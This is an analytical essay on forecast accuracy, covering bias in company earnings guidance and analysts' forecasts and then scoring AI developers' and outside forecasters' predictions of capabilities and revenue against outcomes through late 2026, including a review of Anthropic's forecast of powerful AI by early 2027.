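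She could also give both estimates equal weight, which is where Bates and Granger's procedure starts. Researchers have repeatedly found that simple averages beat combinations with estimated weights, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) cites Smith and Wallis's explanation that estimating the weights adds errors, which can exceed the benefit when the best weights are close to equal. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes research showing that estimated weights can be further from the ideal than equal weights are.

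| Case | Weight on corrected guidance | Combined forecast | Error standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long record, independent errors | 0.69 | 19.8% | 5.0 points |
| Long record, correlation of 0.5 | 0.86 | 21.0% | 5.9 points |
| Two past forecasts, best weights | 0.60 | 19.2% | 5.7 points |
| Two past forecasts, equal weights | 0.50 | 18.5% | 5.8 points |

With only two past forecasts, equal weights make the analyst's forecast less accurate by about a tenth of a point. Forgetting to subtract the bias would matter far more, since combining 30% and 15% with the original weights gives 25.4%. An analyst with limited time should therefore spend most of it estimating the bias and checking whether the past is a good guide to it.

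### When managers bias their forecasts

A company's average past error is a poor guide if its managers' motives have changed. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, tried to predict bias from a company's circumstances instead. They studied 955 forecasts by 600 US companies from 1996 to 2000, after Congress had strengthened the legal protection for forecasts. Each was the company's first annual earnings forecast for a given year, issued on average 191 days before the financial year ended. They measured error as forecast minus actual earnings per share, divided by the share price. The average forecast was too high by 1.6% of the share price, but the median by only 0.3%, so a minority of very optimistic forecasts accounts for much of the average.

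Rogers and Stocken expected managers to bias their forecasts when they had a reason to and were unlikely to get caught. Managers of a company in financial trouble may want to sound optimistic to keep their jobs, while those in an industry with a few dominant companies may want to sound pessimistic to keep potential competitors away. Bias is easier to hide when earnings are hard to predict, because investors can't tell a misleading forecast from an honest mistake. Rogers and Stocken measured this difficulty with an index of five indicators, including how much analysts disagreed and how wrong they had been before.

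The results fit both predictions. At a score of zero on the difficulty index, the coefficient linking financial distress to over-forecasting was 0.012. It rose by 0.062 for each extra point, so at a score of one it was about six times as large. In concentrated industries, the coefficient was close to zero at a score of zero and fell by 0.034 per point, so forecasts became more pessimistic as earnings became harder to predict. The full model, which also included the forecast's horizon and the company's recent share returns, explained about 27% of the variation in errors.

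These correlations don't prove that managers intended to mislead anyone. Managers of a struggling company might sincerely expect a recovery, and honest optimism may also be furthest off when earnings are hard to predict. But strategic bias explains why guidance is too optimistic in troubled companies and too pessimistic in concentrated industries, and it is hard to see why honest mistakes would follow that pattern.

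A company's previous error, by contrast, did not clearly predict its next one. The estimated link was positive but not statistically significant, even among companies with an earlier forecast to check. This seems to conflict with Gong and colleagues' finding that errors persist. The difference may be partly due to a lack of past forecasts, since 62% of the companies in Rogers and Stocken's sample issued a forecast in only one of the five years. Either way, an analyst should be wary of automatically subtracting last year's error. If a company with a good record has since run into trouble, its present circumstances may be more informative than its record.

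Investors discounted company forecasts for predictable bias, but only when the news was good. Rogers and Stocken classed a company's forecast as good news if it was at or above analysts' average forecast, and measured the change in share price from the day before the forecast's release to two days after. For good news, the price rose less when their model predicted that the forecast was too optimistic. At the average predicted bias, their estimates imply a reaction about 9% weaker than for an unbiased forecast, other things being equal.

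Investors' immediate reaction to bad news showed no clear sign of such a discount, apparently because they assumed that a manager who admits to bad news must be telling the truth. Yet bad-news forecasts were, on average, about as over-optimistic as good-news ones. Investors adjusted over the next 30 trading days, when shares returned about 0.7 percentage points less for every extra 1% of the share price by which the model predicted that a bad-news forecast was too high. Rogers and Stocken estimated their model from the whole period, so it drew on errors that investors in 1996 could not yet have seen, which makes investors' failure to match it a little more understandable.

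Stocken told Knowledge at Wharton that investors should look for the incentives behind every forecast and not take bad news at face value. The same advice would apply to anyone who trusts a warning simply because it is unwelcome, since a gloomy forecast can also serve its author's interests.

### Analysts' own errors

Analysts who correct companies' forecasts also make predictable mistakes. Between 1982 and 1998, their median forecast of long-term profit growth was about 14.5% a year, according to Chan and colleagues, while the median company achieved about 9% over five years. The gap was widest for the fifth of companies with the highest forecasts, where the median forecast was 22.4% and median growth was 9.5%. That 9.5% is probably too high, because about 38% of those companies dropped out of the data between the first year and the fifth.

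Analysts had some idea which companies would grow faster. They expected the top fifth to outgrow the bottom fifth by 16.4 percentage points a year, and the actual gap was 7.5. But an investor could have predicted a gap of 5.9 points from dividends alone, since companies that pay out less of their profits have more to invest in growth. Research by Harris, which *Why Do Analysts Issue Long-Term Earnings Growth Forecasts* summarises, found that analysts' long-term forecasts were too high by about seven points a year and less accurate than assuming that earnings would not change.

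Biased forecasts can still contain useful information. Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023), in *Man versus Machine Learning*, trained a statistical model to predict earnings from company accounts, economic data and analysts' forecasts. Compared with the model's predictions, analysts were too optimistic on average, and more so for more distant dates. But their forecasts were among the model's most important inputs, and it would have done worse without them. Linear models, which could not capture more complicated patterns in the data, were less accurate than the analysts. An analyst's long-range forecast, like a company's, should therefore be corrected rather than discarded.

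Analysts also follow management's guidance closely. *Analysts' Incentives to Overweight Management Guidance When Revising Their Short-Term Earnings Forecasts* (Feng and McVay, 2010) examined 4,985 quarterly forecasts that US companies issued between 1994 and 2005. In the 15 days after a company issued guidance, analysts typically moved their median forecast about 83% of the way towards it. If they had expected earnings of $1.00 a share and the company forecast $1.10, they would move to about $1.08.

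Much of analysts' movement toward a company's guidance is sensible, because managers know things that analysts don't. But analysts moved further when the company was about to sell new shares, which could earn their own banks large fees. After controlling for how credible and useful the guidance was, Feng and McVay estimated that analysts adopted an extra 27% of it before such a sale, and that this increased their errors by 40% on average. These figures are uncertain because only 87 of the forecasts preceded a share sale. But the role of fees is more convincing because, among analysts responding to the same guidance, those who worked for investment banks followed it more closely than independent analysts did, and those whose banks later won the business followed it more closely than the rest.

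Analysts may also rely most on guidance when they are least able to check it. *Earnings Predictability And Broker-Analysts' Earnings Forecast Bias* (Eames and Glover, 2017) found that analysts' short-term forecasts were more often too low for companies with unpredictable earnings. Eames and Glover argue that analysts covering such companies have little other information, so managers can more easily guide them down to a target the company can beat.

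This makes it risky to treat analysts' forecasts as independent evidence. If analysts expected 15% growth before a company forecast 30%, and then moved 83% of the way towards the company's number, their new forecast would be about 27.5%. The two forecasts would nearly agree, but mostly because the analysts had followed the company. To avoid counting the company's opinion twice, a forecaster can use analysts' forecasts from before the guidance and subtract the analysts' usual error.

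## How have AI developers' forecasts compared with what happened?

Outsiders can correct a company's forecasts only if they know how wrong its earlier ones were. AI developers' record is short and mostly informal, but enough of their predicted dates have passed since early 2025 to show a rough pattern. Executives' dates have usually been too early, by a few months to about a year so far. However, two official OpenAI statements and Anthropic's forecast of its own revenue were too cautious. Most outside forecasters predicted dates that were too late, by several years on some tests of AI's abilities.

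### Eighteen months of forecasts

The writer Benjamin Todd has made the broadest attempt to score AI forecasts, including his own. Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that when leaders said something would happen in six months, it usually took between six and 18 months.

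Todd also gives numbers for the other groups. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard maths problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025 Todd forecast that the best AI system would score 32% on it by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most forecasts. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at 80% success to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which still looked about right in October.

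The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In October 2026 Todd wrote that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

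Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether that would last, so he often forecast progress somewhere between the new trend and the old one. He also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% looks small but is a doubling, and a system that improves at the same pace from 10% will reach 20%, not 12%.

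His rule of thumb for leaders is harder to apply to longer forecasts. For a six-month promise, slipping by up to a year is the same as taking up to three times as long as promised, so we can't use six-month promises to tell which version is right. The two versions give different dates for OpenAI's automated AI researcher, a goal it announced 29 months before the target date of March 2028. If leaders' forecasts slip by up to a year however far ahead they look, the system should arrive by March 2029. If they take up to three times as long as promised, it could arrive as late as January 2033.

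### Nine statements with deadlines

The table below lists nine statements by AI developers or people who work for them, with the outcomes as of early December 2026. Jessica Taylor, who posts on the forum LessWrong as jessicata, collected the wording of six of them. The table leaves out Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI, whose target date is early 2027.

| Statement | Deadline | Outcome | Delay |
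|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024: AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Not met | 11 months so far |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" | End of 2025 | Debatable | None to about 6 months |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025: AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | About 50% at Anthropic in October 2025, 80% in mid-2026 | About 9 months or more |
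| Amodei, March 2025: AI may write essentially all code | March 2026 | True of some engineers, not of the whole company | Several months so far |
| Musk, 2025: digital superintelligence this year or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Not met so far | Not yet due |
| Julian Schrittwieser (Anthropic), 2025: AI will work alone for eight hours | Mid-2026 | Probably met at 50% success, not at 80% | None at 50% |
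| OpenAI, October 2025: an AI research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI says it met the goal | None |
| OpenAI, 2025: AI will make "very small discoveries" in 2026 | End of 2026 | Far exceeded | Early |
| OpenAI, 2025: AI will make "more significant discoveries" in 2028 and beyond | 2028 | AI had solved hundreds of important open maths problems by October 2026, and seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem | About 15 months early |

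Musk's two forecasts came about a year apart, and the second put his latest possible date a year later than the first. When a forecast date moves back as fast as time passes, an analyst can't correct it by a fixed amount, because the error keeps growing until the event happens. Taylor judged the first forecast "mostly false" but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to grade. Grading is still hard because AI has solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians, while in 2026 OpenAI's own researchers still often had to step in when agents worked on tasks of a few hours.

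Altman made his prediction in a blog post, *Reflections*, where he also wrote that agents "may" "materially change the output of companies" in 2025, which presents the change as a possibility rather than a firm prediction. Some programmers' work had certainly changed by the end of that year. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, said in January 2026 that he had not written any code himself for more than two months, according to Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*. But the typical OpenAI researcher still made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, and the company's agents did not exceed its researchers in total hours worked until that summer. Altman was right if he meant a few pioneers, but at least half a year early if he meant companies in general.

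Schrittwieser's forecast is the most successful of those that named a precise level of ability, but it almost exactly matches what anyone could have predicted from METR's trend. Redwood Research extended that trend to 16 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026, which implies eight hours in the middle of the year, given a doubling time of about six months. The same projection gave three hours at 80% success for the end of the year. AI reached that level in the spring, so it had very probably passed eight hours at 50% by the deadline. The forecast's success is therefore evidence for trend extrapolation at least as much as for listening to people inside AI companies.

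### Did AI write 90% of the code?

People have argued about Amodei's prediction more than any other, and he has graded it himself. He made it at a Council on Foreign Relations event. In the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he never says whose code he meant, but he says programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and how it should fit with other code.

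If he meant all the code in the world, he was badly wrong. When the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and only 20–25% of the code that went into production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but these figures are so far below 90% that even large errors in them wouldn't change the conclusion. But the founder of one AI start-up thought 90% might be right for front-end code, the code for the part of an app that users see.

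A more charitable reading is that Amodei meant code at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined this in October 2025, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. It estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into shared code, and about 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share might have been close to 90% if one counted every useful line, including throwaway scripts, but most people don't mean that when they ask how much code an engineer has written.

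Amodei's accounts have varied. In September 2025 he put the figure at Anthropic at "70, 80, 90%". In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when Benioff asked him to confirm it, he said it applied to many teams but "not uniformly". In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He added that it was a "very weak criterion", and that people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

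Amodei has a point about that misunderstanding, since the original transcript makes clear that engineers would still have work to do. But Anthropic's later figures make it hard to accept that his prediction came true on time. In mid-2026 AI was writing 80% of the company's code, according to CFR's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, which summarises a report by Anthropic. Unless his prediction and the report used different measures, the company had still not reached 90% about 15 months after he predicted it would take three to six. Redwood Research, which was sceptical of his prediction, had guessed nine to 15 months, which was probably also a little too optimistic.

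Redwood Research also tried to estimate how much credibility Amodei should lose. If he thought three to six months was most likely, he might have seen about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months and a 35% chance of missing. The essay's author, who had expected a miss, estimates that he would have earned "a little over 1 bit" of credit from Amodei, meaning he had thought the actual outcome slightly more than twice as likely as Amodei did. That is a modest reason to trust one forecaster over another. The author is more troubled by Amodei's failure to admit the error. He suggests relying on precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents it publishes with its models, because the company has more ways to catch mistakes in them than in an interview.

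### Goals that developers grade themselves

OpenAI met its research-intern goal on time by its own assessment, which is the only one so far. It published its definition of an intern in the same post in which it declared success. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so a system that completed only one task in five could arguably meet it.

The evidence in the post does show a large change. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Agents put in 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour. They also succeeded more often on most kinds of task between January and July. However, an AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the system was unsure. Over the last six months, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a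 person four to eight hours. This hardly disproves the claim, since human interns need help too, but a stricter company could reasonably have declared the goal missed on the same data.

Other predictions are just as hard for outsiders to check. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, guessed that AI would be writing most of the code for some of the company's projects within 12 to 18 months, but only Meta has the figures needed to test that guess.

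OpenAI's statement about discoveries is easier to grade, because mathematicians can check a proof regardless of its source. The company said it expected "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. OpenAI had not ruled out significant discoveries before 2028, but anyone who used 2028 as the expected date would have been more than a year too late.

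In this small set, companies' written statements were more accurate than executives' spoken or personal ones. Every clear miss came from Musk or Amodei, while OpenAI's three official statements came true on time or early. More people presumably check an official statement before it goes out. OpenAI's statements were also less ambitious, since "very small discoveries" are much easier to achieve than superintelligence. Anthropic's official forecast of powerful AI is very ambitious, so it will be a harder test of whether official statements are more accurate.

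The delays in the table range from more than a year early to almost a year late. Their average is close to zero and is a poor guide to the error in any one statement, so it would be a mistake to subtract it from the next forecast. AI developers as a group are more like the manager whose errors go both ways than the one whose forecasts are always three cents too low.

### How outside forecasters did

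Developers' errors look small next to those of many outsiders. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts. Late in 2025 it asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that this was only five problems out of 15, two more than earlier models had solved between them. A few lucky answers can change such a score a lot, but not enough to explain why it reached the level experts forecast for 2030 five years early.

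Something similar happened in spring 2026 with the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% success. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

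In the same survey, the median expert expected AI to reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. If the horizon has doubled about every 170 days since May, it will reach eight hours around the end of 2026. The superforecasters were closer than the experts here, although Todd found them worse overall.

A different group of outsiders did much better. At the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers and followers to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their expectations were therefore much closer to AI companies' than the average expert's are.

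| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

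Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast is the most impressive, because the best score was 2% when the survey began, although OpenAI's o3 model soon raised it to 24%. The Cybench forecast was the least accurate. Some respondents guessed too low because they thought developers would be reluctant to publish high cybersecurity scores, for fear of scrutiny. Respondents were also too doubtful that OpenAI would raise its own rating of biological and chemical risk, which they gave a 30% chance and which did happen.

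These forecasters had no special access to unreleased models. They expected recent progress to continue, and it mostly did. This makes inside knowledge a less likely explanation for why developers beat the LEAP panel on average, since expecting that trend to continue would have been enough.

Epoch AI also split the respondents by when they expected machines to surpass people at every task. Those who said 2030 or earlier were slightly less accurate about 2025 than those who said later, though the difference could easily be chance. A good record on next year's benchmarks is therefore poor evidence about when the most powerful systems will arrive. This matters for AI developers because their successful forecasts so far mostly cover the next year or so, while their most important forecasts concern later dates.

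Company leaders' long-range forecasts differ greatly from those of other forecasters. LEAP's median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and if they do, expects it in 2050. Superforecasters expect it in 2047. Part of the gap with company leaders comes from LEAP's demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform very good professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. But a difference in definitions is unlikely to explain a gap of two decades.

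### Developers' forecasts of their own revenue

AI developers also forecast revenue, which is much easier to measure than capability. These forecasts are the closest match to ordinary financial guidance, although most have reached the public through journalists. Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* reports that early in 2026 Anthropic raised its revenue projections to as much as $18 billion for 2026 and $55 billion for 2027. The 2026 forecast was far too low, and the 2027 forecast already looks too low.

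Anthropic usually publishes its run-rate, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. Willison (2026) lists announced run-rates of about $9 billion at the end of 2025, more than $30 billion in early April and more than $47 billion in May. Todd's figures put the run-rate at around $65 billion by September. Adding up the months between these points gives about $27 billion in actual revenue by mid-September, 50% more than the top of the forecast for the whole year. Even if the run-rate stopped growing then, the year's total would be roughly $45 billion.

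A simple extrapolation would have come much closer than the $18 billion forecast. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the past three years. If the run-rate had climbed smoothly from $9 billion to $90 billion during 2026, revenue for the year would have been about $35 billion, which is still too low.

Amodei knew about this trend but chose not to rely on it, guessing that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. He explained that Anthropic has to order computing power a year or two before it needs it, and that if it bought enough for another tenfold rise and revenue grew only fivefold, it would go bankrupt. A firm in that position has good reason to plan for less growth than it thinks possible, so its revenue forecast may be a poor guide to what it expects from its technology. Growth did slow, but only after the spring. Between May and September, the run-rate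 rose at a pace that would multiply it by about 2.6 in a year.

OpenAI has recently erred in the other direction, by overestimating its revenue. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, reported that the company tried to reassure investors with such a target in October 2026. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. These figures come from unnamed sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to The News International's *OpenAI unveils l fourth-quarter internal revenue targets* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, links the shortfall to a weak reception for the company's latest models.

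A miss of nearly 20% in one quarter is large for a listed company, since listed companies tend to forecast low so they can beat their forecasts. But this was an internal target, which managers may have set high on purpose. The two companies' errors also show a problem with correcting for an industry's average bias, because in the same year and market, one developer's forecast was less than half of what it will probably earn and the other's was about a quarter too high.

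Outsiders also underestimated revenue. The AI Digest respondents expected about half the actual figure for the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd's guess of $225 billion for the leading developers by the end of 2026 is one of the few forecasts that may prove too high.

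### Bold forecasters in a fast period

When AI progress is faster than most people expect, the forecasters who predicted the fastest progress look the best informed, whether or not they are. *AI 2027*, a scenario that outside researchers published in April 2025, describes an extremely fast route to superhuman AI. Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of its speed, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at, and the researchers did not need to run an AI company to produce it. If progress had stalled in 2025, they and the company leaders would have been among the worst forecasters, and the cautious LEAP experts might have looked wise.

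For the same reason, the nine statements in the table are not independent tests. Nearly all depend on whether AI systems would keep getting better at long tasks in programming, research and mathematics, so a single slowdown would have made most of them wrong. They mainly show that developers were right about one very important trend during one two-year period.

The results also depend on which statements are collected. Taylor found that most of the predictions about 2025 that she graded had overestimated progress, which seems to contradict Todd. But she gathered predictions that people chose to make in public, and as she points out, people who expect something dramatic are more likely to announce it. Todd drew much of his evidence from surveys, which also record the views of people who expect little to happen. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reports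 an even worse record, with only one of five settled predictions correct, but this anonymous website sets out to record the "loudest" ones. Nobody has compiled a fair record, which would have to include every dated statement a developer makes, even the dull ones.

### Leaders' reversals on scaling

Events in late 2024 seemed to justify ignoring AI leaders' forecasts altogether. Leaders had long promised that larger models, trained on more data, would keep getting better. Then news reports described disappointing results from the next models at several leading companies, and prominent figures in the industry began to say that future gains would come from elsewhere, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. That December, Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?* that this reversal showed that it was foolish to trust leaders'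 forecasts. They thought leaders knew little more than anyone else and told whichever story suited their interests, and they pointed to the industry's years of over-optimism about self-driving cars.

The essay called it premature to say that scaling had ended, and that judgement has held up well. In early 2026 Amodei told Patel that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, was "continuing to give us gains". He said that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, was improving just as predictably with more computing power. He has an interest in saying this, but Todd also concludes that both methods have kept working, along with letting models compute for longer when answering and better software for running agents. Capabilities have improved faster since 2024 than before.

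So the leaders who lost faith in larger models did so too soon, and forecasters who dismissed their predictions of rapid progress because of that reversal made a worse mistake. The reversal was still an error, and it supports a narrower version of the argument. Leaders can be wrong about which method will produce the next advance and still be roughly right about how fast AI will improve, because a company that gets less than it hoped from one method can invest in another.

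Amodei's account of his own record fits this. He says he has held the same basic view since 2017, when he wrote an internal document arguing that computing power, data and training time mattered far more than clever techniques. He told Patel that models had since improved about as fast as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", but that he might not have predicted how far ahead programming would get. An error of a year or two is small over a decade, but most of the forecasts in the table looked no more than a year or two ahead.

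## What does Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 show?

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI is the clearest test so far of capability guidance against trend extrapolation, because the two gave very different predictions. In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote down what each implied for the following year. With most of that year now past, AI has improved faster than the trend he extrapolated but, on most measures, far more slowly than Anthropic's forecast seemed to require.

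### Three versions of the forecast

Greenblatt found three versions of the forecast. The most strongly worded version, which uses the words "we expect", appears in Anthropic's post about its submission to the White House, not in the submission itself.

| Where | Wording | Rough chance by mid-2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", but might "take much longer" | Anything from small to large |
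| Submission to the White House, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Perhaps 25% or more |
| Anthropic's post about the submission | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | More than 50% |

A reader who gave powerful AI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 could agree with the whole essay. Greenblatt finds it strange that Anthropic's post cites the essay as its source for the much stronger claim. The dates also differ, since the submission's window runs to the end of 2027.

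The submission also says that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt reads this as a probability of maybe 80%. If the monthly chance is zero until October 2026 and constant after that, an 80% chance by January 2029 implies about 40% by July 2027. If the monthly chance rises over time, the figure for July 2027 is lower, and Greenblatt thinks the submission could be consistent with 25%.

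Greenblatt assumed, as a working figure, that Anthropic meant a 50% chance. This choice affects how much the result should change our views. If Anthropic meant 50% and Greenblatt's own estimate was 6%, a miss is only about 1.9 times as likely on his view as on Anthropic's. If Anthropic meant 25%, the ratio is 1.25, and a miss would be almost no evidence about whom to trust. A hit would be much stronger evidence, because it is about eight times as likely at 50% as at 6%. Since a miss is weak evidence by itself, it helps to know what should have happened along the way.

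### The path to powerful AI

"Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is hard to test, so Greenblatt restated the forecast as abilities that people could check. In his version, powerful AI could do AI research and development with virtually no human help, at a pace at least comparable to that of people. Given enough background information, it could also do nearly all the remote research work of most companies and laboratories in most scientific fields. It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. His version does not require enough computing power to do all this work everywhere at once.

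Greenblatt inferred these abilities from Anthropic's description and invited the company to correct him. His inference that powerful AI could replace a whole company is debatable, because an AI system could be smarter than any Nobel Prize winner and still lack the variety of thinking among a company's employees. Greenblatt considered this reading of the description but rejected it because Anthropic often calls powerful AI a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

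Anthropic had published almost no predictions for the months before powerful AI, apart from Amodei's claim about AI writing 90% of code. Greenblatt therefore derived his own from the *AI 2027* scenario. He placed powerful AI in the scenario's September 2027 and judged that real progress in October 2025 matched the scenario's June 2025, 27 months earlier. Anthropic's forecast left only 17 months, until March 2027, so he compressed those 27 months to about 60% of their length.

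| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Tasks that take an engineer 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
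| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | – | Powerful AI |

In June 2026, for example, an AI system would usually succeed when asked to write efficient, production-ready software for running DeepSeek V3 on Amazon's Trainium chips. The lengths in the table imply a doubling about every two months until March 2026 and about once a month after that.

This is Greenblatt's reconstruction, and Anthropic never endorsed it. Anthropic could have expected slower progress followed by a breakthrough, in which case missing the early dates would be weaker evidence against its forecast. But a forecaster who expects a breakthrough at a particular time needs a reason for the timing, and in its submission Anthropic cited "current research trajectories", which suggests fairly steady progress.

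### Why Greenblatt gave it 6%

Greenblatt's main argument was that the path required much faster progress than METR's trend, which implied that AI would complete 16-hour tasks with 50% success, and three-hour tasks with 80% success, by the end of 2026. By then, he expected AI to complete engineering tasks of nearly a day inside AI companies and to make research engineers about 1.75 times as productive. His forecast for December 2026 was therefore similar to the path's forecast for March 2026.

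Greenblatt considered several reasons why progress might beat the trend. AI could speed up its own development, but he estimated that even making engineers ten times faster would make AI progress only about 70% faster. Researchers might make a major breakthrough, but breakthroughs of that kind in automating software engineering seemed to happen about once a decade. Each doubling of the time horizon might also be easier than the one before, because a system that can notice and fix its own mistakes can keep working for longer. Greenblatt accepted that this could happen eventually, but Anthropic's forecast required it to take almost full effect within the next two doublings.

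He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend itself. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do software engineering on its own, so the relevant history was short. Someone who had watched it go from useless to decent in that time could reasonably expect another 18 months to make a huge difference. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times faster by the end of 2026.

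Even then, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would be less likely than not. METR compares AI with good engineers, whereas full automation requires AI to beat the best ones at their hardest tasks. The last few skills might take a long time to automate, and he thought powerful AI could come one to four years after automated engineering. If AI had followed the path exactly until June 2026, he would have raised his probability only to about 15%. Much of his disagreement with Anthropic was therefore about what would happen after AI could do engineering, which METR's trend doesn't measure.

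### How late 2026 compares

AI advanced faster than Greenblatt's trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's finding that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Greenblatt's trend, which doubles about every six months, would not have reached 27 hours until around May 2027, so AI was roughly half a year ahead of it. AI was slightly further ahead at 80% success, having passed three hours in the spring. The comparison at 50% success is less exact because METR changed its tasks.

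He could have done better with more recent data. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had calculated doubling times of about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days for the longer history. If he had started from METR's equivalent of about three hours in October 2025 and doubled it every 135 days, he would have predicted a little over 20 hours for late November 2026. Extrapolating a trend also takes judgement, because the forecaster has to decide how much of the past to use.

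The path to powerful AI concerns real work inside an AI company, so comparing it with METR's result requires converting that result first. Greenblatt originally halved METR's figures, but by spring 2026 he thought horizons on randomly chosen company tasks were two or three times shorter than METR's. That reduces METR's 27 hours to about nine to 14, a little more than a working day. The path had reached this level in March, so AI was about eight months behind it. If "many months" means at least four, or roughly 700 working hours, the horizon was at least 50 times too short for the path's September level.

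Measurement error is unlikely to close a gap that large. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. AI companies also have unreleased models better than their public ones, but these would have to be dramatically better to match the path.

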